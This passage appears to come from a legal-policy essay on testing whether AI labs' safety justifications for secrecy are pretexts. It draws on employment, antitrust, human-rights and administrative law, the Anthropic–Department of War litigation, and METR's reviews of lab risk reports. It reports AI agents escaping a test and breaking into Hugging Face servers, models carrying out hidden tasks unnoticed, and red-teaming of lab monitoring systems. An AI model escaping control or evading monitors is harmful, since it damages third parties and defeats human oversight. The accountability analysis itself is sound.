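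*Hartman v. Moore* (2006) applied the test to an executive's claim that postal inspectors had pushed for his prosecution because he criticised the postal service. The Court kept the same-decision rule but held that the plaintiff in such a case must also show there was no probable cause to prosecute, partly because the inspector with the grudge doesn't make the final decision. Labs also separate the people who want something from the people who decide, so a sales director's email is weaker evidence of pretext if a safety committee made the decision without seeing the email.

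An AI lab benefited from this rule in March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a contract dispute over the model Claude. Anthropic publicly refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The President then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

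The government argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted its terms. The judge rejected that comparison and said the government had to show that it would have done the same, not just that it could have, if Anthropic had held the same position without speaking out. The department had used Claude under these restrictions since March 2025 without complaint. If the contract had been the only problem, it would presumably just have stopped using Claude. The judge distinguished another case from 2026, which the government had won because its order rested on a legitimate security concern and the hostile remarks appeared only in accompanying talking points. The ruling in Anthropic's favour was preliminary and found only that the company was likely to succeed.

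The difference between "could" and "would" helps outsiders because almost any lab could build a safety case for withholding a powerful model. Outsiders can also use a lab's honest account of its motives to meet part of the test. When OpenAI hid its reasoning traces in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons, so an outsider need not prove that competition played a part. The remaining question is whether OpenAI would have hidden them if monitoring had been its only reason.

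Even within American law, the consequences of proving that the decision would have been the same anyway vary. An official who proves this wins outright. Under the employment statute, as Congress amended it in 1991, an employer who lets race influence a decision has broken the law even if it would have made the same decision otherwise. Proving this only spares the employer from paying damages or giving the worker the job.

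### Antitrust law: support the reason, then look for a milder measure

Antitrust courts focus less on motive. *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) sets out the usual sequence for agreements that restrain trade. The challenger must first prove substantial harm to competition, and the company must then support a business justification. If it does, the challenger can still win by showing that the company could reasonably achieve the same benefit with less harm.

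In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the appeals court in Washington applied a similar sequence to a monopolist acting alone. The ruling shows what "support" means. Microsoft had built its web browser into Windows in ways that hurt a rival browser. It defended two of its design choices with only general claims about the benefits of integration, and the court held it liable for them. Microsoft gave specific technical reasons for a third, which made Windows sometimes ignore the user's choice of browser. The government didn't rebut those reasons, so Microsoft won on that point.

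Companies have also tried to justify secrecy on safety grounds. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted them for reviewing claims. The dentists said that insurers who relied on X-rays might refuse necessary treatment. The Supreme Court found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim, and objected to the idea that customers should have less information in case they chose badly. More recently, Apple offered security justifications in *Epic v. Apple*.

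The first step makes this law hard to use against a lab. A company acting alone may usually refuse to share its work with rivals, so withholding weights would seldom count as unlawful exclusion. The last step is limited too, because the Supreme Court warned judges in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) not to strike down a restriction merely because they could imagine a slightly milder one.

### The European and trade-law tests

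The European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting rights for purposes it does not allow. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights applied this rule to a case of mixed motives. Georgia had arrested a former prime minister, Ivane Merabishvili, on suspicion of crimes including embezzlement. Seven months later, guards secretly took him from his cell at night to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a former president's finances and another politician's death.

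The court asked which purpose was predominant, meaning the one that mainly drove the authorities. It did not find that an improper purpose had predominated at the time of the arrest. But by the night of the secret meeting, the authorities were detaining him mainly to extract information, and the court found a violation by nine votes to eight. A genuine reason can therefore become a cover while the measure stays the same. When a lab keeps something secret for years, outsiders should check whether its original reason is still the main one. The test also covers cases that are not strictly pretexts, where a legitimate purpose contributed to the decision but was secondary.

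World trade law lets a state break ordinary trade rules to protect life or health, but the state must justify the measure and may not use it as "a disguised restriction on international trade", for example to protect domestic producers. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes. In 2007 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that such a ban could be necessary. But Brazil had exempted some neighbouring countries for reasons unrelated to health, and it lost. The judges could reach that result from how the ban was designed and applied, without deciding what Brazilian officials had privately wanted.

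| Scheme | Who starts | What shifts the burden | Threshold | What a finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | The worker, by showing a suspicious rejection | The employer must then produce a reason; persuasion stays with the worker | More likely than not | Back pay, damages or the job |
| Retaliation | The target, by showing that protected speech was a substantial motive | The official must then prove that the same decision would have followed | More likely than not, for both sides | Damages or an order to stop |
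| Antitrust | The challenger, by showing substantial harm to competition | The company must support a justification; the challenger may then show a less restrictive alternative | More likely than not | An order to change the conduct; triple damages in private suits |
| European human rights | The applicant, but the court weighs all the material | No fixed shift; a state that withholds evidence risks an inference against it | Beyond reasonable doubt, which circumstantial evidence can meet | A declaration of a violation, often with compensation |
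| World trade | The complaining state, by showing a breach of a trade rule | The defending state must then justify its measure | Enough evidence to raise a presumption that the other side must rebut | The state changes the measure or faces authorised sanctions |

### One lab, three results

Suppose a lab called Alder shows customers its model's full reasoning traces. In February, one of its safety researchers warns that a few traces contain usable advice on chemical weapons and proposes a filter to remove them. In April, a sales director complains that a rival is training on the traces. In May, Alder hides all traces from everyone and cites only chemical weapons as the reason. The minutes of the May meeting record both concerns without ranking them. In July, Alder tests the filter for the first time, and it misses 40 of 100 dangerous traces.

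Under the employment scheme, Alder probably wins. An outsider can make the first showing, because Alder used to publish the traces and hiding them hurt a rival. The researcher then testifies about the danger. To prove that the danger was not a true reason, the outsider would have to explain away both a warning that predated the sales complaint and minutes that mention the warning.

Alder probably loses under the same-decision test if competition counts as the improper motive. The minutes and the timing suggest that competition was a substantial factor, so Alder has to prove that it would have hidden every trace even without that motive. Yet Alder did nothing for three months after the warning, and its own researcher had only asked for a filter. The July result could have justified hiding everything, but nobody had seen it in May.

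Suppose also that this is an antitrust case, and that Alder dominates its market and its decision shut out rivals. Alder supports its reason with the dangerous traces from February, and the challenger proposes the filter as a less restrictive alternative. The July test now matters because the issue is whether the filter works. A filter that misses two dangerous traces in five is a poor substitute, so Alder probably wins unless the challenger can suggest something better.

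### Rules made for other defendants

A lab could fairly object that none of these rules was designed for AI labs. Employment law forbids particular motives, but companies are allowed to keep secrets to protect revenue. Judges also infer discrimination from an unexplained rejection because, in their experience, employers rarely reject qualified people for no reason. Companies keep secrets all the time, so an unexplained secret is much less suspicious than an unexplained rejection.

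Rules for governments also fit AI labs poorly. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court enforced a duty to give genuine reasons, but that duty binds federal agencies, not private labs. The same-decision test protects speakers from the state, and Anthropic was the speaker in its dispute with the Department of War. A law that forced labs to prove their motives might violate their freedom of speech.

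The objection is convincing against using the schemes to impose penalties, since no regulator should fine a lab merely because it had mixed motives or could not prove which one prevailed. It is less convincing against using them to decide what to believe. A lab that gives a safety reason is asking for trust, and it holds the documents that could justify that trust. A dated memo or a test result would often be enough, and if the evidence is dangerous, the lab can show it to a reader in confidence.

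Wrongly withholding weights is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing them. A lab that fails to meet its burden of proof should therefore face closer inspection or lose some public trust, but that failure alone is a poor reason to order publication.

### Which scheme to use

Judges have the least choice about who must prove what, and how strongly, because the legal claim before them usually determines both. If a state accuses a lab of making a false statement about risk, the state should carry the burden of persuasion throughout, since a finding against the lab brings a penalty and damages its reputation.

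A regulator deciding what a lab must disclose would do better with the antitrust sequence, without the requirement to prove harm to competition. The lab would confidentially give the regulator evidence for its reason for withholding each item, and the regulator would then propose narrower ways to protect the same information. This uses the lab's superior knowledge and can produce a sensible disclosure order even if nobody establishes the lab's motive.

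Journalists should meet the same burden of proof as the worker in a discrimination case. They cannot compel documents, and a lab may stay silent on its lawyers' advice. Calling a safety reason a pretext is a serious accusation, so a reporter should have evidence that makes it more likely true than not. As in *Hicks*, disproving the stated reason would not be enough to show what the real one was.

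Researchers can often avoid the question of motive by building the filter that a lab says would not work and measuring how much it misses. This experiment tests whether a less restrictive alternative to secrecy would work.

A large customer can apply the same-decision test in a negotiation by asking whether the lab would show it the traces in return for an enforceable promise not to train on them. If the lab agrees without any other vetting, its main worry was probably distillation. Ordinary customers and members of the public can at least apply the minimum from *Burdine* and ask whether the lab has given a reason specific enough to contest. If it hasn't, they have no grounds to rely on the reason, though they can't yet call it a pretext.

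## Getting evidence that the lab controls

Most of the evidence about why a lab keeps something secret is in the lab's files or its staff's memories. An outsider can find a little of it online and get much more with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. The cheap methods should come first, partly because courts usually want some sign of a problem before they allow the expensive ones.

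### From archived pages to sworn testimony

| Means | Who can use it | What it tends to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements and archived web pages | Anyone | The wording and date of each reason, and changes that the lab made without announcing them |
| Filings with courts, securities regulators and state agencies | Anyone, once they are public | Statements for investors or judges, often with a penalty for falsehood |
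| Written questions | Anyone, though legislators and large customers are likelier to get an answer | A more specific reason, or a refusal with a date on it |
| Regulators' information powers | Agencies, within the limits of their statutes | Internal documents and data, mostly confidential |
| Whistleblowers | Journalists, regulators, legislators and lawyers | What people said at meetings, and which documents to ask for |
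| Subpoenas and discovery | Parties to a lawsuit, prosecutors and congressional committees | Emails, drafts, minutes and testimony under oath |

Filings are useful because labs write them for a different audience than their public announcements. A lab might tell the public that it hides reasoning traces for safety, and tell investors that copying by rivals threatens its revenue. Both statements could be true, but the filing would show a motive that the announcement left out.

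A complaint in a lawsuit is weaker evidence, since it contains only one side's allegations. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, yet missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", so it does not claim to know first-hand that they are true. For now, an outsider can use the complaint as a list of things to check.

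Written questions work best when they are narrow, such as whether anyone outside the lab has read a redacted appendix. Senator Richard Blumenthal put questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). A single senator cannot compel a reply, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. Even a voluntary answer gives outsiders another dated statement to compare with the original.

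Some regulators can require labs to hand over evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports on their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies to learn about their partnerships. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. But regulators have to keep much of what they receive confidential, so a journalist may learn only that an inquiry took place.

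Discovery reaches further into a company's files than any of these, but it requires a lawsuit, and a federal judge will dismiss a suit whose factual allegations don't make the claim plausible. Someone who suspects a pretext may therefore need some evidence of it before they can use discovery to get more. If the suit survives, they can also give the company a list of topics and require it to send someone prepared to testify about them on its behalf. This helps when a lab's announcements come from people who weren't in the meetings where the decisions were made.

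### Inside sources and the October 2026 dismissals

Employees can report things that nobody wrote down, such as a danger that was discussed at a meeting but didn't change anyone's mind. But they may have seen only part of the decision, or have a grievance, so an investigator should treat their accounts mainly as a guide to which documents and witnesses to seek.

California's SB 53 protects some lab employees who report safety problems. A developer of frontier models may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway, a stricter version of the test in *Mt. Healthy*.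 The Act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among those who can receive protected reports. Federal law separately protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang managed programmes on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

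The three accounts of what OpenAI said in private differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it but they had not finished doing so. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

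On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that colleagues could no longer tell what was allowed. They denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

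This isn't enough evidence to call OpenAI's reason a pretext. OpenAI has publicly given a category of misconduct without naming a particular act, so outsiders cannot test its claim. But an employer may have privacy or legal grounds for withholding the details. Three people can also break the same policy in different ways, so the differences between the accounts don't show that OpenAI changed its story. Outsiders could settle much more with the investigation report, the policy as it stood in September, Korbak's messages to METR and the email system's access logs, but OpenAI holds most of these.

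Whatever OpenAI's motive was, employees who do not know which conversations could get them fired will probably talk less. That would leave outsiders with fewer inside sources and make a lack of internal complaints weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Outside reviewers also need staff who will answer technical questions frankly.

The reaction was mostly critical of OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral observer, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals expose the risks of letting labs police themselves. The researchers had written in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Altman had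 said that he would give outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but nobody has shown that the dismissals caused this.

### The record first, the officials later

American courts rarely let people who challenge a federal agency start by questioning officials about their motives. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had approved money for a motorway through a park in Memphis, although the law forbade this if a feasible and prudent alternative existed. He had published no findings. When residents sued, the government defended him with sworn statements written for the lawsuit, and the Court sent the case back for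 a judge to review the full record Volpe had before him.

Volpe had not explained his decision when he made it, so the Court said the judge might have to question the officials. If officials did explain a decision when they made it, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how the two stages work. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. States, cities and immigrant groups sued. In June 2018 the government gave the court the documents that Ross had supposedly considered, then added a new memo from Ross. He disclosed in it that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it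 would request the question.

The challengers argued that documents from those earlier months must be missing. The trial judge ordered the government to complete the record, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. At the same hearing, the judge allowed discovery outside the record, including questioning some officials under oath. He later ordered Ross to testify, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold, and Ross never testified.

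The Supreme Court held that the judge had ordered the wider discovery too early and at that point should at most have ordered the missing documents. But the Court still considered the evidence from that discovery, because the 12,000 added pages showed that voting rights had played an insignificant part in the decision, which largely justified the order in hindsight. A trial judge can't count on this, since the same order would have been a mistake if the pages had shown nothing improper.

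Private labs have no administrative record, and discovery in an ordinary lawsuit does not have to follow this sequence. The sequence still makes sense for a regulator or reviewer, who can first ask for everything the decision-makers had in front of them and look for gaps, such as a cited memo that the lab has not supplied or a meeting without minutes. Those gaps can then justify a request for private messages and interviews. Because the lab assembles the first set of documents, an employee should certify in writing that it is complete.

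### Reading a secret without publishing it

A lab may answer that the documents themselves are dangerous or valuable. Courts have several ways to examine such material without publishing it. The simplest is *in camera* review, in which the judge reads the document privately and decides whether the secrecy claim holds. Freedom-of-information law expressly allows this. It works well for a few pages whose meaning is plain, but a judge may not know whether a paragraph on model training would help a competitor, and the party seeking disclosure can't explain why it wouldn't without having read it.

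A protective order lets the opposing side see confidential material. The judge limits who may read it and what they may do with it, and can punish anyone who breaks the terms. The strictest orders admit only outside lawyers and approved experts, not the clients. In 2024, authors who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed to inspect its training data at an OpenAI office, on a secure computer without internet access. The same arrangement could let experts examine reasoning traces.

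When a judge has too much to read, a court can appoint a special master, usually a lawyer or retired judge with relevant expertise. In the 1980s, *The Washington Post* sought thousands of pages of classified documents about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The trial judge appointed a lawyer experienced in national security to draw a representative sample and set out the arguments on each side, but the judge still made the decision. A master could similarly sample a lab's hidden traces and report how many contain anything dangerous.

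Outsiders don't need a court if a lab lets an independent reviewer read the full text and tell the public whether the redactions are fair. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and those reviews are the best evidence so far of how well the method works.

### What METR could see and what it couldn't

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review.

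METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in a similar way. On 11 February 2026, a small METR team received the draft, including the five passages that Anthropic planned to redact. The team could discuss the text with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in document comments. Anthropic also supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. After reading the first draft of METR's review, Anthropic revised the report, and METR withdrew two of its significant criticisms and six minor ones.

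METR examined what the redactions covered, whether the published reasons for them held up, whether they struck a fair balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency, and whether the hidden text bore on any of METR's disagreements with the report. Its answers were largely favourable to Anthropic. But METR was comparing the published reasons with the redacted text, and a passage can be genuine intellectual property and still have been removed because somebody found it embarrassing. The question about METR's disagreements helps here, since a lab has less reason to hide a passage that would not change a critic's mind.

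The more revealing information was outside the redacted passages. Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention, but it told METR privately that those experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. METR was largely reassured to learn that staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. Neither disclosure had been in the draft, so a reader could not have detected the omissions by counting redaction footnotes.

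METR could judge only the evidence it received, and some of it was hard to verify from outside the company. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first given answers suggesting that it could, and changed them after Anthropic followed up. METR did not know enough about the follow-up to tell how much pressure those five had felt.

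Anthropic also had power over what METR published. A nondisclosure agreement let it remove sensitive information from METR's review and, during this trial period, veto publication altogether. METR reworded one minor point, about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of the previous model. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. A similar redaction process shortened METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts, which included some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and said that none had affected the report's conclusions or tone.

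Access has since widened. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, and METR reviewed two sections of the August report in October and November. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to unpublished information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier work with companies. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Such tests can find faults that a lab doesn't know about and so could not have disclosed.

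All of this still depends on the labs' consent. A reviewer that publishes harsh findings may not get access next time, and one that expects this may soften its wording without being asked. Labs can also reasonably worry that each reviewer is another target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator could ease both problems by choosing the reviewer, guaranteeing access and setting security standards.

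### Property and privilege

American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide company, objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish companies' test data. For several years the government had promised to keep such data confidential. The Supreme Court held that publishing data submitted under that promise would be a taking, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. Monsanto had no such expectation for data submitted after the promise ended. The Court left the law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

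In 2002, Philip Morris and other tobacco companies won a broader victory against a Massachusetts law that let the state publish their cigarette ingredient lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. No official had promised secrecy, but a federal appeals court in Boston found that the companies could expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret. Hattingh's warning about promising AI companies secrecy too early rests partly on this ruling. He suggests that states could make disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as protection from liability.

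These cases restrict publication much more than inspection. A training method keeps most of its commercial value if a regulator reads it in confidence. In lawsuits, too, companies have no absolute right to withhold trade secrets from discovery, and judges usually handle such secrets through protective orders.

Attorney–client privilege is a bigger obstacle. It covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and a judge will not normally weigh the privilege against the other side's need for the evidence. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a marketing discussion does not make it privileged. A company that withholds documents on this ground must usually list them, much as an agency does in a Vaughn index.

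Privilege also affects which motives discovery can uncover. The other side can obtain a sales director's complaint about copying, but probably not a lawyer's warning that published traces could help a plaintiff. Finding plenty of evidence that a lab worried about competition, and none that it worried about liability, therefore doesn't show that liability played no part.

### When a refusal counts against the lab

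Judges and juries may sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt its case. The party must have controlled the evidence and had a duty to keep or produce it. In federal court, a jury may draw this inference from lost electronic data only if the party is also found to have meant to deprive its opponent of the data. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), the judge found that Google had let staff chats disappear with that intent, and told the jury it could infer that the chats would have been unfavourable to Google. If a company defies an order to produce documents, the judge can go further and treat the disputed fact as proven.

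Courts generally don't infer that withheld evidence is damaging when a company validly claims privilege, because people would avoid asking for legal advice if doing so counted against them. A refusal also proves little when the person asking had no right to an answer, as when a lab ignores a journalist's question.

Outside court, a refusal is stronger evidence of pretext when a sincere lab could easily have agreed. Alder, our imaginary lab, hid its traces after both a chemical-weapons warning and a sales complaint. If a blogger asks Alder to publish the dangerous traces and it declines, the refusal is no evidence of pretext. But if a regulator asks only for the minutes of the May meeting, offers to read them at Alder's office without taking copies, and lets Alder redact any chemical details and legal advice, safety can hardly explain a refusal. The regulator may reasonably infer that the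 minutes contain something Alder does not want known, although it could be an embarrassing testing failure unrelated to sales.

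## How courts infer pretext from the way a decision was made

People who want to conceal a reason usually avoid writing it down, and a group may agree on a decision without its members comparing their reasons. Judges therefore look at how the decision was made, including who started it, when the stated reason first appeared, and what happened when somebody suggested another way to reach the same goal.

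### What Arlington Heights told judges to look for

The standard list comes from the Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A developer wanted to build subsidised, racially integrated housing in a suburb of Chicago where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black. The village allowed only detached houses on the site and refused to change its rules. The Court held that the developer had to prove a discriminatory purpose, though not that it was the only purpose or even the main one. It listed the kinds of evidence that could help:

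- the effect of the decision, and whether it falls more heavily on one group
- the historical background, especially earlier decisions with a discriminatory purpose
- the specific sequence of events that led to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures in substance, where the considerations that the decision-maker normally treats as important favour the opposite result
- what the decision-makers said at the time, in minutes, reports and public statements

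The Court said it would be suspicious if a town had always allowed flats on a piece of land, then changed the rule as soon as it learned of a plan for integrated housing. But Arlington Heights's rule for the site dated from 1959. The town followed its normal procedure and even held extra hearings, and its officials talked almost entirely about zoning. The refusal fell more heavily on minorities, but the developer failed to prove that this was the town's purpose.

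Outsiders can use most of these factors to test a lab's reasons for secrecy, but the effect of the decision is of little use. Secrecy about a valuable model nearly always hurts competitors, whether the lab wanted to hurt them or to prevent a disaster. The history of the decision and the sequence of events leading to it can better distinguish between those motives.

### The census question

The best-known American case in which a court found that a government agency had given a pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support his decision, but concluded, by five votes to four, that his explanation appeared to be contrived.

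Ross began working to add the question about a week after he took office, and nothing in the files connected this early work with voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". He tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could act without a request.

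Commerce staff also suggested that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division might ask for the data. The division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General directly. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's request letter. In the letter, the department asked specifically for a census question, although an agency that needs data would normally ask only for the data. The department also declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways to provide the data.

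Commerce's early start is weak evidence by itself. New ministers often arrive with a policy and then ask their lawyers how to justify it, and the Court saw nothing improper in that. Commerce's approaches to other agencies are stronger evidence, because somebody who wanted voting-rights data would have had no reason to start with the immigration courts. The Justice Department might still have come to want the data sincerely, even if the idea came from Commerce, but its refusal to discuss alternatives makes that less likely. An agency that really needed data would usually want to know whether a better source existed. The Court found no single step defective and relied on all of them together.

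Ross's decision was vulnerable because voting rights was the only reason he had given for it. The U.S. Supreme Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency might also have had unstated ones. Politics, public relations, interest groups and foreign relations routinely influence policy, and they don't invalidate a decision if the stated reason is also genuine. If Ross had given a second, genuine reason, the decision might have survived when the voting-rights reason failed, but he had given the Court no other explanation to review.

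The Court also did not have to identify Ross's real reasons. The trial judge had concluded that those reasons were unknown but unrelated to voting rights, and that the challengers had not proved discrimination.

Because it matters when an organisation gives only one reason, careful organisations have an incentive to list several. OpenAI gave several unranked reasons for hiding its reasoning traces, which was more candid than citing only monitoring but also harder to disprove. Outsiders can apply the same-decision test to each reason in such a list.

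The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department for a better explanation and did not forbid the question. The administration dropped the question two weeks later, with the forms due at the printers. The President instead ordered agencies to share their existing records with the Census Bureau, which was close to what the Bureau had originally recommended to Ross.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

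Judges in the census case had to reconstruct a year of internal messages, whereas officials in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War announced much of their thinking on social media. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the main findings in that dispute in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

Lin first considered how the department had treated Anthropic before the dispute. It had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's disputed restrictions on Claude were already in force at the time. The department offered no evidence that anyone there had previously considered the company a security risk.

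On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of it or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. It is hard to believe both that a supplier is likely to commit sabotage and that the military should force it to keep supplying.

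Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and the President's ban and Hegseth's designation followed the next day. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo that served as the formal justification. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this statement as direct evidence that Anthropic's public criticism had influenced the decision.

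The measures also went far beyond the government's stated concern that Anthropic might interfere with military operations. Lin noted that the President's ban would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government's lawyer later conceded that this instruction had no legal effect, and answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had issued it.

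The law Hegseth relied on required him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, which discussed no such measures. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose post was in research and engineering, wrote it. He said a reorganisation had given his office that responsibility. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, and before Anthropic heard of it, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

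The government had recently won a case that looked similar, *AFGE v. Trump* (2026). Federal employees' unions said an executive order ending collective bargaining at many agencies retaliated against them for opposing the President, but the hostile remarks appeared only in the accompanying talking points.

Lin distinguished that case on two grounds. In Anthropic's case the hostile language was in the measures themselves, and the government had not identified a legitimate security reason for such broad prohibitions. The second ground is more useful to outsiders, because a lawyer can easily delete hostile language from an order, but rewording alone can't make the order's scope match a real danger.

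### The later rulings disagree

Lin's March ruling was provisional. She decided the case in August, after the government had produced its full record, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Almost all the documents supporting the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the lawsuit. The only other document was a preliminary report by a vendor, which contained no evidence of the supposed risks.

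The government's reasons had also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. A week later, Michael made a second declaration that discussed only future updates. The government eventually told Lin that live access was not the department's "true concern".

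Michael may have dropped the claim because he realised he had misunderstood the technology, but that wouldn't explain why the department kept the designation without what had looked like its main justification. An outsider should check whether an organisation reconsiders its decision when its reason turns out to be wrong, or just finds another reason.

The government argued that Hegseth was entitled to prefer a result in advance, citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022). In that case, the Supreme Court let the Biden administration end a policy of returning asylum seekers to Mexico while they waited for a hearing, although opponents said the administration had already made up its mind. The agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had studied before. In Anthropic's case, Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion. Lin found the stated reasons pretextual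 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

An appeals court in Washington has since reached a very different result. Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, which sends challenges directly to that court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April and rejected Anthropic's challenge on 25 September. The majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one and that the majority found "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk.

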